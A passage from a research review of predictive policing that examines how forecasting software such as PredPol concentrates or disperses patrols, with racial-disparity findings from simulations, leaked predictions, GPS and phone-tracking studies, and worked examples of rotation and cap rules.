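The researchers ran each method with 40 officers and with 400, with all types of crime and with aggravated assaults only, and with and without reports from residents. They ran each of these eight settings 20 times. In the four settings with reports, residents report 40 percent of crimes, an average based on national reporting rates. In the other four, the records include only crimes that officers detect.

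The table shows the number of settings, out of eight, in which each result occurred.

| | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread officers most evenly across neighborhoods | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Spread officers least evenly | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Became less even over the 300 days | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Gap in police share between Black and White neighborhoods grew | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Gap in police-to-crime ratio between Black and White neighborhoods grew | 6 | 4 | 6 |

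The first three rows are the same whether you measure evenness by the Gini of police numbers or of police-to-crime ratios. PredPol was also the most accurate method on average in seven settings, meaning its officers detected the largest share of crimes. But by the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate in six.

Patrols became less even under PredPol in every setting, and in most settings faster than under either map. Evenness changed most slowly under the one-year map in six settings. Semsar and colleagues suggest that the one-year map's patrols might end up more even than PredPol's in a longer simulation, but they did not run one.

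The starting data probably explain part of this pattern. The simulation treats the records from before 2019 as complete. By February, the one-month map used only records that the simulated patrols and residents had produced, while the one-year map still used some of the complete records at the end of the run. In the urn model of Ensign and colleagues, a large stock of old records also slows the feedback loop. PredPol had that stock too, so its faster change most likely comes from the temporary boost it gives a place after every new crime. The boost puts extra weight on the newest records, which depend most on where officers have just been.

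These counts don't show how large the differences were. All eight settings also cover the same city and the same 300 days, so a result in six of them is much weaker evidence than the same result in six cities.

### When the over-policed neighborhoods were White

PredPol's simulated patrols shifted toward Black neighborhoods over time when it used only aggravated assaults, but toward White neighborhoods in most settings when it used all types of crime. In the all-crime simulations, all but two of the neighborhoods that PredPol over-policed most often were White, among them Mount Vernon and Canton. Given the same crimes, the two maps mostly over-policed Black neighborhoods. Sandtown-Winchester, a Black neighborhood, was among the most over-policed under all three methods.

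Over-policing here is relative to crime, and Black neighborhoods still received more police on average in most simulations.

The drift also makes the racial gap hard to interpret. In every setting where the gap narrowed, officers had started out favoring neighborhoods of one race and were moving toward those of the other. If the drift continued, the gap would close and then reopen in the opposite direction. A city that measured the gap while it was narrowing would think its patrols were becoming fairer.

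### How much the detection assumption matters

The assumption that one officer detects half of the crimes in a neighborhood is probably too high. In the settings with reports, a crime has a 40 percent chance of being recorded without an officer in the neighborhood and a 70 percent chance with one, assuming that a crime both reported and detected counts once. In the settings without reports, a neighborhood with no officers produces no records. Real records depend far less on patrols, because most of them come from public reports, so the simulated feedback loop is probably stronger than a real one.

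In *FairSense*, She, Biswas and colleagues (2025) tested how much such assumptions matter. They adapted the Bogotá simulation so that crimes near the 50 cells chosen each day were more likely to be recorded, and ran it with 105 combinations of assumptions. The average difference between districts' over-policing scores grew from under 1 percent to about 22 percent.

The most important assumption was the chance of recording a crime outside the hot spots, which explained 69 percent of the variation in how much the unfairness grew. The chance of recording one inside them explained 5 percent. The comparison is a little uneven because She and colleagues varied the outside chance from 20 to 50 percent and the inside chance only from 80 to 100 percent. Still, the allocation clearly becomes less unfair as a city records more crime in places without patrols.

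Semsar and colleagues also applied the same 40 percent reporting rate to every neighborhood and crime type, so a reporting gap like Bogotá's could not appear in their results. That rate is too low for aggravated assault, which victims report more often. The simulated patrols also did not prevent any crime.

The unit of analysis also matters. A method that kept officers on one corner of a neighborhood for 300 days would get the same score as one that moved them around the neighborhood. The researchers calculated the Gini separately for each day, so it can't capture repeated targeting. Detecting that requires smaller areas and a measure of change over time.

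### Accuracy, compactness and change in Camden and Chicago

Adepeju and colleagues compared forecasting methods on 250-meter cells in Camden and on Chicago's South Side. They tested three types of crime in each place. Each method selected 20 percent of the area every day for 100 days, starting in late September 2011. They used past records and sent out no patrols, so the selections could not feed back into the crime data.

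They tested four methods, plus a random choice of cells as a baseline:

- The **self-exciting model** works like PredPol's, but a crime can also raise the forecast up to 300 meters away.
- The **smoothed map** uses the last 60 days of crime and treats all of those days alike.
- **Prospective hot-spotting** raises the risk within 400 meters of each crime for two months, with the most weight on the newest crimes.
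- The **scan statistic**, a method from epidemiology for finding disease outbreaks, looks for clusters of crime that are still active.

The table gives averages over the six combinations of place and crime type, calculated from their results.

| Method | Share of crimes in selected cells | Clumpiness | Cells replaced from one day to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-exciting model | 55% | 0.26 | 2% |
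| Smoothed map | 48% | 0.64 | 3% |
| Prospective hot-spotting | 50% | 0.33 | 16% |
| Scan statistic | 43% | 0.49 | 12% |
| Random choice | 37% | −0.25 | 63% |

The self-exciting model captured the most crime in all six comparisons. Its cells were also the most scattered in five of them, and Adepeju and colleagues warn that the cells may be too spread out for officers to patrol. The smoothed map produced the most compact hot spots in five of the six.

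The two methods produce very different maps on a single day, but both maps change little over time. The self-exciting model replaced fewer cells per day than the smoothed map in four of the six comparisons. For vehicle theft in Chicago, the fitted model showed no sign that one theft led to others, so its predictions relied only on a steady background rate, estimated from about seven months of records. It selected the same cells for 100 days, and those cells still contained slightly more thefts than those selected by any other method.

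Prospective hot-spotting caught about as much crime as an ordinary smoothed map while replacing about five times as many cells a day. For violence in Camden, it replaced about 16 cells a day. Both methods use roughly two months of crime, but prospective hot-spotting gives recent crimes more weight. It was about five percentage points less accurate than the self-exciting model.

The methods also found different crimes. In Camden, the self-exciting model found all but 10 of the 223 shoplifting incidents that any method found. In the other five comparisons, each method found a substantial number of crimes that the others missed, so methods with similar accuracy can send officers to different places.

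These results are limited evidence about patrols because no department can patrol 20 percent of a city well, and a shorter list could change more or less from day to day. It is also hard to tell from daily changes how often the same places are targeted over a whole year.

### The Los Angeles and Kent trials

Mohler and colleagues compared a self-exciting model with crime analysts. Each day, the model and an analyst separately placed the same number of 150-meter boxes on a map, usually 20 per shift. In three Los Angeles police divisions, a random draw decided which map officers received that day. The officers did not know there were two kinds. The trials covered 510 days between late 2011 and early 2013. In Kent, officers received neither map, so the researchers compared only the forecasts.

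The model's boxes contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' boxes. In Maidstone, one of the two Kent divisions, 9.8 percent of crimes fell in the model's boxes and 6.8 percent in the analyst's. In Southwest Division in Los Angeles, the shares were 4.7 and 2.1 percent, with each map measured on days when officers were not using it.

The model's boxes also moved much less. In Southwest, 97 percent of them were in the same place the next day, and 62 percent were still there 30 days later. For the analyst's boxes, the figures were 27 percent and 3 percent. The division has room for about 1,500 such boxes, so two random lists of 20 would share about 1 percent of their boxes.

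The analysts in Los Angeles worked mainly from maps of the past seven days and put their boxes where crimes had just happened. The model used a year of crime data, and most of its top-ranked boxes probably ranked high because of their background crime rates.

Some of the analysts' dispersion came from inaccurate predictions. Between 8 and 19 percent of their boxes, depending on the division, were in places with no recorded crime during the experiment. Analysts also used different methods. The Maidstone analyst focused on places linked to known repeat offenders, and those boxes clustered more than the ones in Southwest, though less than the model's.

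The accuracy comparison has the same problem of unequal data. The analysts predicted crime about as accurately as a count of the past seven days would have. Mohler and colleagues tested the model against counts of three and seven days, but not against a count of the past year. In Pittsburgh, a simple moving average predicted serious violence better than a self-exciting model. The Los Angeles result may therefore show mainly that a year of data gives better predictions than a week of data.

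Crime fell by an estimated 7.4 percent at average patrol levels when officers used the model's map. The reduction with the analysts' maps was about half as large and not statistically significant. The 7.4 percent estimate compares the model's patrols with no patrols in the boxes. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of program ratings, rates the program "Promising" but wrongly describes the estimate as an improvement over the analysts' patrols. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) acknowledge that the trial was too imprecise to show that the model prevented more crime than the analysts did.

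### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

Brantingham, who co-founded PredPol with Mohler, used the same trial with colleagues to test whether the model changed who police arrested. They compared arrests on days with the model's map to arrests on days with the analysts' maps, adjusting for one division that had fewer model days. The totals below add up their figures for the three divisions.

| | Analyst days | Model days |
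|---|---|---|
| All arrests in the three divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black people's share of arrests inside the boxes | 49% | 56% |

The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly, either in the divisions as a whole or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled, but the model's boxes also had about twice as much recorded crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

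Because so few arrests happened inside the boxes, the test had a good chance of detecting a racial difference only if Black people's share of those arrests changed by roughly 13 percentage points or more. The division totals are even less sensitive. Only 3 to 6 percent of all arrests happened inside boxes, so even a doubling of those arrests would be hard to see in the totals.

The test could not detect most effects of concentrating patrols. Both maps sent officers to small boxes, so the test can't show what would have happened without hot-spot patrols. If both maps had sent too many patrols to Black and Latino neighborhoods, the difference between them could still have been zero. Model and analyst days alternated at random in the same places, so effects that build up over months, such as lost trust or a feedback loop in the records, would have spread to both kinds of day. The researchers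 also added up the arrests in all boxes, so their figures can't show whether police kept making arrests on the same blocks.

Arrests are also a small part of policing, making up only about 1.6 percent of the roughly 1.5 million contacts the Los Angeles police had with the public in a typical year. Brantingham and colleagues note that stops and searches could have risen without a rise in arrests, though they consider this unlikely. They also say that the test can't show whether the arrests under both maps were biased to begin with.

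The trial's figures allow a rough comparison of police-to-crime ratios. Officers spent about a tenth more time in the model's boxes than in the analysts', but the model's boxes had about 2.2 times as much recorded crime, so they got about half as much patrol time per recorded crime. By that measure, they were less over-policed than the analysts' boxes, even though residents saw officers come back day after day.

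Jabri compared boxes with and without patrols, which covers some of what the Los Angeles test could not. In November 2019, a large American jurisdiction added burglary to the crimes its software forecast, which changed the list of boxes to patrol. The software kept calculating the old list in the background, so Jabri could see which boxes would have received patrols without the change.

Arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people in the patrolled boxes, but not among Black people. There was also weaker evidence that patrols led to more arrests of Black people in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion. These effects come from sending officers to a box, so patrols based on an ordinary map might have the same effects.

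### Data window, target and number of cells

The clearest evidence concerns how much past crime data a method uses. With a year of data, the Los Angeles model kept most of its boxes in place for a month, while an analyst using a week of data moved almost all of them. Pittsburgh's moving average, an ordinary hot-spot method, also kept most of its list unchanged. Weighting matters too, since prospective hot-spotting moved its cells far more than a smoothed map with a similar data window.

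A short window of crime data can concentrate patrols more on any one day while reducing repeated targeting. A month of crime leaves many neighborhoods with few records, so a map based on it can crowd officers into a few neighborhoods today and into different ones next month. The Baltimore and Los Angeles results can therefore both be right. The shortest window gave the least even patrols in Baltimore, but those figures measure inequality on each day, while the Los Angeles figures measure how often boxes stay in place.

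What a model forecasts can affect dispersion even more than the length of its data window. Fitzpatrick and colleagues retrained their models on a rolling two years of data, which on its own would favor chronic hot spots. Even so, the hot spots from the model that forecast rises above each cell's usual level were far more dispersed than those from the moving average. In Baltimore, adding other crimes to aggravated assault reversed the racial direction of PredPol's drift. It also made police-to-crime ratios more unequal in most settings, for both PredPol and the one-year map.

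The evidence that the number of cells affects concentration comes more from arithmetic than from experiments. With 20 boxes out of about 1,500, as in Southwest Division, the Gini of boxes on any one day is about 0.99 whether a model, a map or an analyst chose them. A longer list would lower it. None of these studies changed the window, the target and the number of cells one at a time in the same city, so their relative importance is uncertain. The formula also has some effect, since PredPol and the one-year map behaved differently in Baltimore with the same data.

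## What do records from working police forces show?

In ordinary use, prediction software directed police to the same neighborhoods day after day, sometimes for years. Those neighborhoods usually had more Black, Latino and low-income residents than the rest of the city. But officers often ignored the predictions, or drove past the predicted locations in less than a minute. Location data from patrol cars and phones show that police time is very unevenly spread in any case, partly because officers spend much of it on calls and on the main roads between them.

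### Six million leaked predictions

PredPol did not publish its predictions, so researchers such as Lum and Isaac could only simulate them. In 2020, journalists from the technology news site Gizmodo found the actual predictions on an unsecured server. The Markup (2021) analyzed them with Gizmodo.

The two outlets downloaded 7.8 million predictions for 70 customers. They kept the 38 American city and county agencies with at least six months of data, and dropped predictions from before an agency started using the software or after it stopped. That left 5.9 million predictions between February 2018 and January 2021, or about 210 per agency per day. Each was a 500-foot box for officers to patrol during a particular shift.

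The Markup assigned every prediction to a census block group, an area with roughly 600 to 3,000 residents, because this was the smallest unit with recent data on race and income. It then compared the jurisdiction as a whole to the 5 percent of block groups with the most predictions and to the 5 percent with the fewest.

The software predicted crime in some neighborhoods many times a day. Two block groups in Decatur, Georgia, each had more than 11,000 predictions in almost three years, or over ten a day. A third of the city's low-income households lived in those two block groups. One block group of 1,810 people in Jacksonville, Texas, had 12,187 predictions in 613 days, or nearly 20 a day. In ten of the 38 jurisdictions, the software predicted crime in blocks with public housing nearly every day.

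About 10 percent of block groups had no predictions, so the footprint was about 90 percent. This overstates how dispersed the program was, because block groups are far too large for this measure. Those in the data contained 28 city blocks on average, so a prediction for a box the size of one block caused about 28 blocks to be counted as covered.

The counts also don't show how predictions are spread within a block group. Ten predictions a day could mean ten different boxes, or the same five boxes on two shifts. Residents would experience these quite differently, and you need counts for individual boxes to tell them apart.

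### Who lived in the most-targeted areas

In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted block groups had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction overall. In 27, they had a larger share of households earning less than $45,000 a year. The least-targeted block groups were disproportionately White in 28 jurisdictions. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), The Markup's news story on the same data, reports that many areas with few suggested patrols went years without a single prediction.

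Across all block groups, the relationship was weaker. The Markup calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between the number of predictions and the makeup of the population. The median across jurisdictions was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents, −0.26 for White residents and 0.27 for low-income households. Predictions were therefore weakly correlated with both race and income, to about the same degree.

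Block-group data can also hide differences between individual blocks. The Markup looked at 135 block groups whose population had changed little since the 2010 census, which allowed it to use older data for individual blocks. In 89 of them, the most-targeted block had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the median block, compared with about half expected by chance. Even in block groups with a White majority, predictions mostly fell on the blocks where more Black and Latino people lived. However, these 135 were only about 2 percent of all the block groups.

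Ten jurisdictions did not follow the general pattern. In some of them, many predictions were for shopping center parking lots or main roads in richer, Whiter areas. The Markup counted these predictions as targeting nearby residents, although patrols there would mostly have encountered shoppers and drivers.

### PredPol's reply

PredPol, which changed its name to Geolitica in 2021, confirmed that the reports appeared to come from its software, but its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said Jacksonville had doubled up some of its shifts, and the files for at least 20 departments included test reports from after they had stopped using the software. The Markup had already removed predictions from outside the dates when departments used the software. It kept Jacksonville's because the police there had received them. Even half of Jacksonville's total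 would be about ten predictions a day in one block group.

MacDonald also said that areas got more predictions because people there reported more crime. That could well be true, and The Markup's analysis can't refute it, because it did not compare the predictions with crime. Without that comparison, you can't calculate a police-to-crime ratio or tell whether an area got more patrols than it needed. The leak is good evidence of repeated targeting and of who lived in the targeted places, but it isn't enough to establish over-policing. Even if MacDonald is right, the predictions may still have been unfair, since differences in reporting were enough to send patrols to the wrong districts in Bogotá.

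The leak also undercuts the claim that PredPol avoids predicting crimes that officers discover themselves. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 predictions for drug-related offenses. MacDonald replied that the company advises against such predictions but leaves the decision to each agency.

### Did officers follow the predictions?

The Markup asked for records of the time officers spent in the boxes, and nearly every agency refused. Portage, Michigan, supplied two days' worth. In Plainfield, New Jersey, the records showed officers responding to less than 2 percent of predictions, though the department may not have logged every visit. The police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they had never shown the predictions to individual officers, so an entropy score calculated from those predictions would not measure how its patrols were dispersed.

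At the 11 agencies that released arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction that day. Officers may have mostly ignored the predictions, or their patrols may have rarely led to arrests, as in Pittsburgh. At one public housing complex in Jacksonville, the software predicted assaults about five times a day for 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there during that period, four of them for assault or domestic violence.

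In *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), The Markup later checked Plainfield's predictions against crime reports and found that fewer than 1 percent were correct. A low rate is normal for such small places and short periods. A box with 12 relevant crimes a year, which would be a very bad block, has one in fewer than 2 percent of its 730 twelve-hour shifts. Judging the software would require comparing its success rate with that of boxes picked at random or from a simple crime map. The low rate is still discouraging for an officer who expects to find a crime in the box, however good the model is.

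### Time at the boxes in Los Angeles

The best public record of the patrols officers actually carried out is in the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, the police department's civilian watchdog. By then, the department used PredPol for vehicle theft and for burglary and theft from vehicles. The software produced new maps for two 12-hour periods a day.

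The Inspector General downloaded the GPS records of police vehicles for January 2019. Officers made 24,247 visits that month to 1,359 different boxes, which cover about 2.6 percent of the city's land. The box count and land share exclude any boxes that the software selected but officers did not visit.

| Length of visit | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds or less | 56% |
| 31 seconds to 1 minute | 17% |
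| 1 to 5 minutes | 18% |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 3% |
| More than 10 minutes | 5% |

Most of these visits were probably just cars driving through. The average visit lasted a little over three minutes, but Dau and colleagues cite research that officers need to stay 10 to 15 minutes to deter crime effectively.

Visits were also unevenly spread, which the list of boxes alone would not show. About a third of the boxes had three visits or fewer in the month, and two-thirds had ten or fewer. Based on the Inspector General's table of visits per box, the 196 boxes with more than 30 visits, about 14 percent of all boxes, must have had at least 53 percent of all visits.

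The most-visited box had 458 visits and contained a police facility, as did another with 189 visits. Other busy boxes were near police stations, at major intersections or at shopping centers. The Inspector General concluded that PredPol's effect on communities seemed limited, since most visits were short and most boxes had few of them. That conclusion is reasonable for a typical box. But 45 boxes had more than 100 visits each, an average of more than three a day, and the records can't show how many of those visits were related to the prediction.

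The department tracked time in PredPol boxes with software from the data company Palantir, which relied on officers to enter a code when they arrived and left, and with PredPol's own system, which used GPS. For 2018, Palantir recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire division and 9 hours in Harbor, while PredPol recorded 901 and 373. Devonshire therefore got about 430 times as much patrol time as Harbor by Palantir's count, and 2.4 times as much by PredPol's. The Inspector General gave up on comparing patrol time and crime by division.

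A second Los Angeles program, Operation LASER, marked larger zones for extra patrols against violent crime. Police vehicles spent 138,498 hours in those zones in 2018, but they were not in service for 51 percent of that time. The department deliberately counted parked cars because an empty patrol car can still deter crime. However, three divisions had drawn a zone that included a police facility, so cars in the station lot counted as patrols.

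The measured dispersion also depends on which hours are counted. The effective number of divisions is 7.7 out of 14 with all hours included, but 9.3 with only cars in service, so the way commanders drew the zones made patrols look more concentrated than they were.

Even the in-service time was mostly not extra patrol. Officers coded 39 percent of it as being at the scene of a call or other dispatch, and 14 percent, or about 30 minutes per zone per day, as stops and other activity they started themselves. They coded only 2 percent as extra patrol and 1 percent as PredPol.

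Seven months after the review, the department announced changes to its use of PredPol, the *Los Angeles Times* (2019) reported.

### Where patrol cars spend their time

The GPS study of Antwerp covers all the work of the tracked patrol cars, whether or not officers had a list of hot spots. Dau and colleagues found that police time was about as concentrated as crime, with a Gini coefficient of 0.89 for police time and 0.92 for the 52,512 crimes recorded in 2019. About 75 of the city's 31,000 street segments received a quarter of all police time, and about 580 received half.

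The streets where police spent the most time were mostly not the streets with the most crime. For every week of the year, Dau and colleagues listed the 100 segments with the most police time and the 100 with the most crime. Over the whole year, about 23 percent of the segments on one list were also on the other. For the top ten, the overlap was 2 percent. They conclude that police presence appears to be unrelated to local crime.

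That conclusion is probably too strong. If no street had appeared on a list twice, each list would have included about 5,200 segments over the year, or 17 percent of the city. Two unrelated lists would then overlap by about 17 percent, and by much less if streets repeated, which they surely did. An overlap of 23 percent is low, but higher than expected by chance. The study's correlations don't settle the question either, because they compare daily totals for the whole city. They show that police did not spend more time on the road on days with more crime, but not whether streets with more crime got more police.

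The mismatch between patrols and crime has several ordinary causes. Cars have to use the long roads that connect the city, whatever their destination. Many signals came from streets near the station where all the patrol cars park. Patrols may also have prevented crime on the streets they used most, which would make well-placed patrols look misplaced. In addition, police presence was highest between 9 a.m. and 2 p.m., while crime peaked at noon and 5 p.m.

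On days when Antwerp's police cars spent more hours on patrol, police time was more concentrated, with a correlation of about 0.6 between hours and concentration at the busiest streets. The extra hours seem to have gone disproportionately to streets that already had a lot of police, so adding patrols may not spread them out.

Davies and Bowers (2020), in *Patterns in the supply and demand of urban policing*, found a similar effect of the road network in London. They compared five months of police vehicle tracking with calls for service on each street segment, and modeled the difference using the street layout. Central streets, which many routes pass through, had more police than their calls would justify.

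*Police equilibrium* (2023) applied the same idea to 100 tracked vehicles in a mid-sized European police force. Most streets got relatively more police presence than calls alone would warrant. This may be mostly because calls are rare, not because the city has too many police. If most streets have no calls in a given period, any of them that a patrol car drives down will have a surplus, even when officers are short of time. The police-to-crime ratio has the same weakness in small areas.

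Measuring where officers go by choice requires separating their time on calls from their free time. *Using Automated Vehicle Locator Data to Classify Discretionary Police Patrol* (2025) did this for 5,878 street segments in Manchester, New Hampshire, using 9.7 million GPS points from 2022 and 2023. On 55 percent of the segments, officers were free of calls for about half of the time they spent there. On the rest, they were free for an average of 36 to 38 percent of the time.

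The streets with the highest share of free time clustered together, but no measure of crime predicted where the clusters were. Disadvantaged areas, places with many people around and places with many traffic calls were more likely to be in them. The study's summary suggests that free patrol time may not go where it would prevent the most crime. But the study measures free time as a share rather than an amount, and a street with a lot of crime generates a lot of calls, which lower its share even if officers also choose to patrol it often.

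### Police time and race in 21 American cities

Patrol car GPS data are available only for cities that share them, and they miss foot patrols. In *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using anonymous location data from phone apps. They looked for phones that appeared in a police station on at least five days in a month, then for a typical shift, in which the phone left home, went to a station, moved around the city, returned to the station and went home. They identified 9,833 likely patrol officers in 21 large cities between February and November 2017.

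They added up the time these phones spent in each census block group, excluding time when a phone was moving faster than 50 miles per hour. The number of officers they found in each city had a 0.98 correlation with FBI figures for the size of the force, but the correlation was 0.49 for officers per resident.

The table shows how much more time police spent in a neighborhood when a group's share of residents was 10 percentage points higher. The second and third columns are calculated from the coefficients Chen and colleagues report.

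| Group | All 21 cities together | Compared with the same city | Also adjusted for neighborhood conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.6% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Hispanic | 5.2% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Asian | 3.7% | 3.0% | no clear difference |

A neighborhood where 80 percent of residents are Black would get about 31 percent more police time than one with no Black residents, after adjusting for population, income, education, homicides in and near the neighborhood, and the share of households that returned their census forms (a rough measure of community ties).

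The remaining gap may be partly due to need for police that the adjustment misses. Chen and colleagues had a good reason to choose homicide, since police presence has little influence on whether someone reports one. But most neighborhoods have no homicides in a year, and officers spend much of their time on other calls. Checks with other measures, including New York's non-emergency calls, did not substantially change the results. Chen and colleagues do not say whether the extra police time was too much, too little or right, and this can't be determined from their data.

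Racial makeup alone also accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in police time between neighborhoods. The full model, including differences between cities, accounts for about 17 percent. Most of the variation comes from things the study did not measure, possibly road layout and the location of police stations, as in Antwerp.

The racial gap in police time varied a lot between cities. Boston's police spent about as much time in the neighborhoods with the largest shares of Black residents as in those with the largest shares of White residents. In Charlotte, the difference was over 100 hours, and social and economic conditions explained almost all of it. In Austin, the gap was smaller, but adding race to the model improved its explanation of police time by 27 percent.

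The timing of the gap within a shift may help explain it. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, police time was generally not skewed by race in the first hour of a shift, and more officers went into Black neighborhoods around the third hour. Beat assignments may therefore not be the main cause. If so, the remaining explanations would be the calls officers respond to, the orders they get during the shift and their own habits, none of which would appear on a list of hot spots.

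In the six cities with data on arrest locations, including New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, neighborhoods with more Black residents had more arrests. Differences in police time accounted for 57 percent of this gap, and more arrests per hour of police time accounted for the other 43 percent. A city that spread its patrols more evenly could therefore still have a large racial gap in arrests.

### Measuring the list or the patrols

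The invented city of 100 cells shows that the dispersion of a list can differ greatly from the dispersion of patrols. The effective number of cells on the list was 2 for the fixed program and 52 for the rotating one. Suppose the program takes up 1 percent of police time, about twice the share in Pittsburgh, and officers spread the other 99 percent evenly over the city. The effective number for all police time is then 99.8 for the fixed program and 100 for the rotating one. Real police time is spread much less evenly, but the program would still be hard to detect in it.

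So a department needs to measure both and record which visits it made because of the list. Los Angeles's two tracking systems show how easily those records go wrong.

The gap between planned and delivered patrols varies a lot between programs. Pittsburgh's officers delivered 79 percent of the planned time. Dau and colleagues cite two other hot-spot studies in which officers delivered 53 and 67 percent. If officers skip some places more than others, a well-dispersed list of patrol locations can still produce concentrated patrols.

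Assignments sometimes change where officers go. *Police Patrols and Crime* (Blanes i Vidal and Mastrobuoni, 2018) studied a policy that aimed to raise police presence in more than 6,000 small areas. GPS devices worn by officers showed clear jumps in patrolling. The *Dallas AVL Experiment* (2015) tested whether detailed data on patrol locations gave police managers more control over where officers went. It covered 232 beats and 873 tracked vehicles, according to CrimeSolutions. Its results suggest that in a city as spread out as Dallas, this information does not help commanders allocate patrols across large areas.

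## How can patrols be spread out, and how much crime prevention is lost?

A department can spread its patrols by rotating them among places with nearly equal forecasts, by limiting how often it sends them to any one place, or by reserving part of the list for temporary hot spots. The loss in crime prevention depends mostly on how much less crime the added places have than the ones they replace, so rotating among places with nearly equal forecasts loses almost none. Pittsburgh's mix of chronic and temporary hot spots captured about 1.5 percentage points less of the city's serious violent crime than chronic hot spots alone would have. The loss is much larger if officers have so many places to cover that each visit becomes too short to deter anyone.

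### The case for concentration

The strongest argument for concentrating patrols is that it usually reduces crime. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review published by the Campbell Collaboration, covers 65 studies containing 78 tests. There were noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder in 62 of the tests. The average effect was 0.132 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. It was 0.109 in randomized trials and 0.171 in weaker designs.

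An effect measured in standard deviations is hard to convert into a number of crimes, and it changes depending on whether researchers count crimes per week or per year. Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, therefore recalculated the results as ratios of crime counts before and after. They estimated that hot-spot policing cut crime by 16 percent, about twice the 8.1 percent estimated with the older measure. They used the same body of studies, so the recalculation adds no new evidence that the patrols work.

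Braga and colleagues also looked at whether crime moved to nearby streets. In 29 of 40 tests, the results leaned toward less crime in the surrounding area, and the average effect there was a reduction of 0.086 standard deviations. Only one study, of foot patrols in Philadelphia, found statistically significant displacement.

The search for studies ended in February 2017. Since then, the Home Office has combined results from 16 police forces in England and Wales. Violence and robbery in hot spots were 7 percent lower on days with patrols than on days without them (confidence interval 2 to 10.7 percent).

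These studies compare hot-spot policing with ordinary policing. They don't compare a list of hot spots that stays the same all year with one that rotates, so they can't show that officers need to keep returning to the same streets. Only seven of the 65 studies in the Campbell review measured relations between police and residents. In one of the seven, in St. Louis County, residents' trust in the police fell in the short term where officers did extra patrols, but after the patrols ended, residents were more willing to cooperate with police than before.

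### Choosing two of five cells

Suppose a department can patrol two of five cells each week. The model's forecast is 0.30 crimes a week in cell A, 0.29 in B, 0.28 in C, 0.10 in D and 0.05 in E. If officers always go to A and B, the patrolled cells have 0.59 forecast crimes a week, and C gets no patrols all year because its forecast is 0.01 lower than B's.

**Random choice among similar cells.** The department identifies cells whose expected crime is too close to separate, here A, B and C, and draws two of them at random each week. Each cell is on the list about two weeks out of three. The three possible pairs have 0.59, 0.58 and 0.57 expected crimes, an average of 0.58, so the department loses less than 2 percent of the crime it could have captured by always choosing the best pair.

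A fixed rotation gives the same averages and guarantees each cell its share, but offenders could learn the schedule. A random draw is harder to predict, although one cell may get a few more weeks than another by chance. Either way, the average depends on how many cells the department includes in the group. If it adds D, the average falls to 0.485, a loss of 18 percent.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues recommend choosing randomly among chronic hot spots with similar predicted probabilities, to reduce disparities between places with similar needs. HunchLab, the software used in the Philadelphia predictive policing experiment, also slightly randomized which of the top cells it picked, but because its developers had heard from another city that officers got bored of going back to the same place.

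The department can also **cap** the share of weeks that any cell is on the list. Analysts count how often each cell has been listed, skip any cell that has reached its limit, and move down to the next one. With a cap of 75 percent, A and B can each have three weeks out of four and C can have two, for an average of 0.583 crimes. With a cap of 50 percent, A, B and C can fill only three-quarters of the places, so D has to fill the rest and the average drops to 0.485.

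The crime prevention lost to a cap rises sharply once the department runs out of similar cells. A cap can also take patrols away from a street in the middle of a violent dispute. Pittsburgh's weekly switch between halves of each police zone worked as a 50 percent cap.

**Selection in proportion to score** gives every cell some chance of being chosen, and a cell with twice the forecast has twice the chance. The five scores add up to 1.02 and there are two places, so A's chance is 2 × 0.30 / 1.02, or 59 percent. The others have chances of 57, 55, 20 and 10 percent.

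To draw two different cells with exactly these chances, you can lay the cells end to end on a line two units long, each as long as its chance. You pick a random number between 0 and 1, then select the cell at that point and the cell one unit further along. For example, 0.25 gives the points 0.25 and 1.25, which fall in A and C. If a cell's chance would be above 100 percent, it goes on the list every week and the others share the remaining places.

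The average is then 0.52 crimes a week, a loss of 12 percent. In return, each cell's share of patrols equals its share of expected crime, so the program's police-to-crime ratios are all 1. Every cell also has some chance of a patrol, which is a condition for correcting feedback in the crime data.

Assigning patrols in proportion to crime across a whole city would shift many of them away from the worst places. Pittsburgh's top 36 chronic hot spots each week had about 11 percent of the serious violent crime, so they would get only about 11 percent of the patrols. A department could limit the loss of crime prevention by drawing patrol locations only from a shortlist of the worst places.

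With **a quota for temporary hot spots**, analysts fill a fixed number of places on the patrol list from the chronic ranking and the rest from the temporary one, as in Pittsburgh. Suppose D normally has 0.04 crimes a week, so its forecast of 0.10 is the largest rise of the five. The list is then A and D, with 0.40 expected crimes.

| Rule | Expected crimes per week in the two patrolled cells | Loss compared with the top two | Share of weeks for the most-selected cell |
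|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top two | 0.59 | none | 100% |
| Random two of the top three | 0.58 | 2% | 67% |
| In proportion to score | 0.52 | 12% | 59% |
| Cap of 50 percent | 0.485 | 18% | 50% |
| All five cells equally | 0.41 | 31% | 40% |
| One chronic and one temporary place | 0.40 | 32% | 100% |

The quota looks worst in this table partly because C is such a strong candidate for the second place on the list. The quota also keeps A on the list every week because it doesn't change how the chronic place is filled. Combining a quota with random choice among the chronic cells would deal with both problems.

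### Limiting differences between groups

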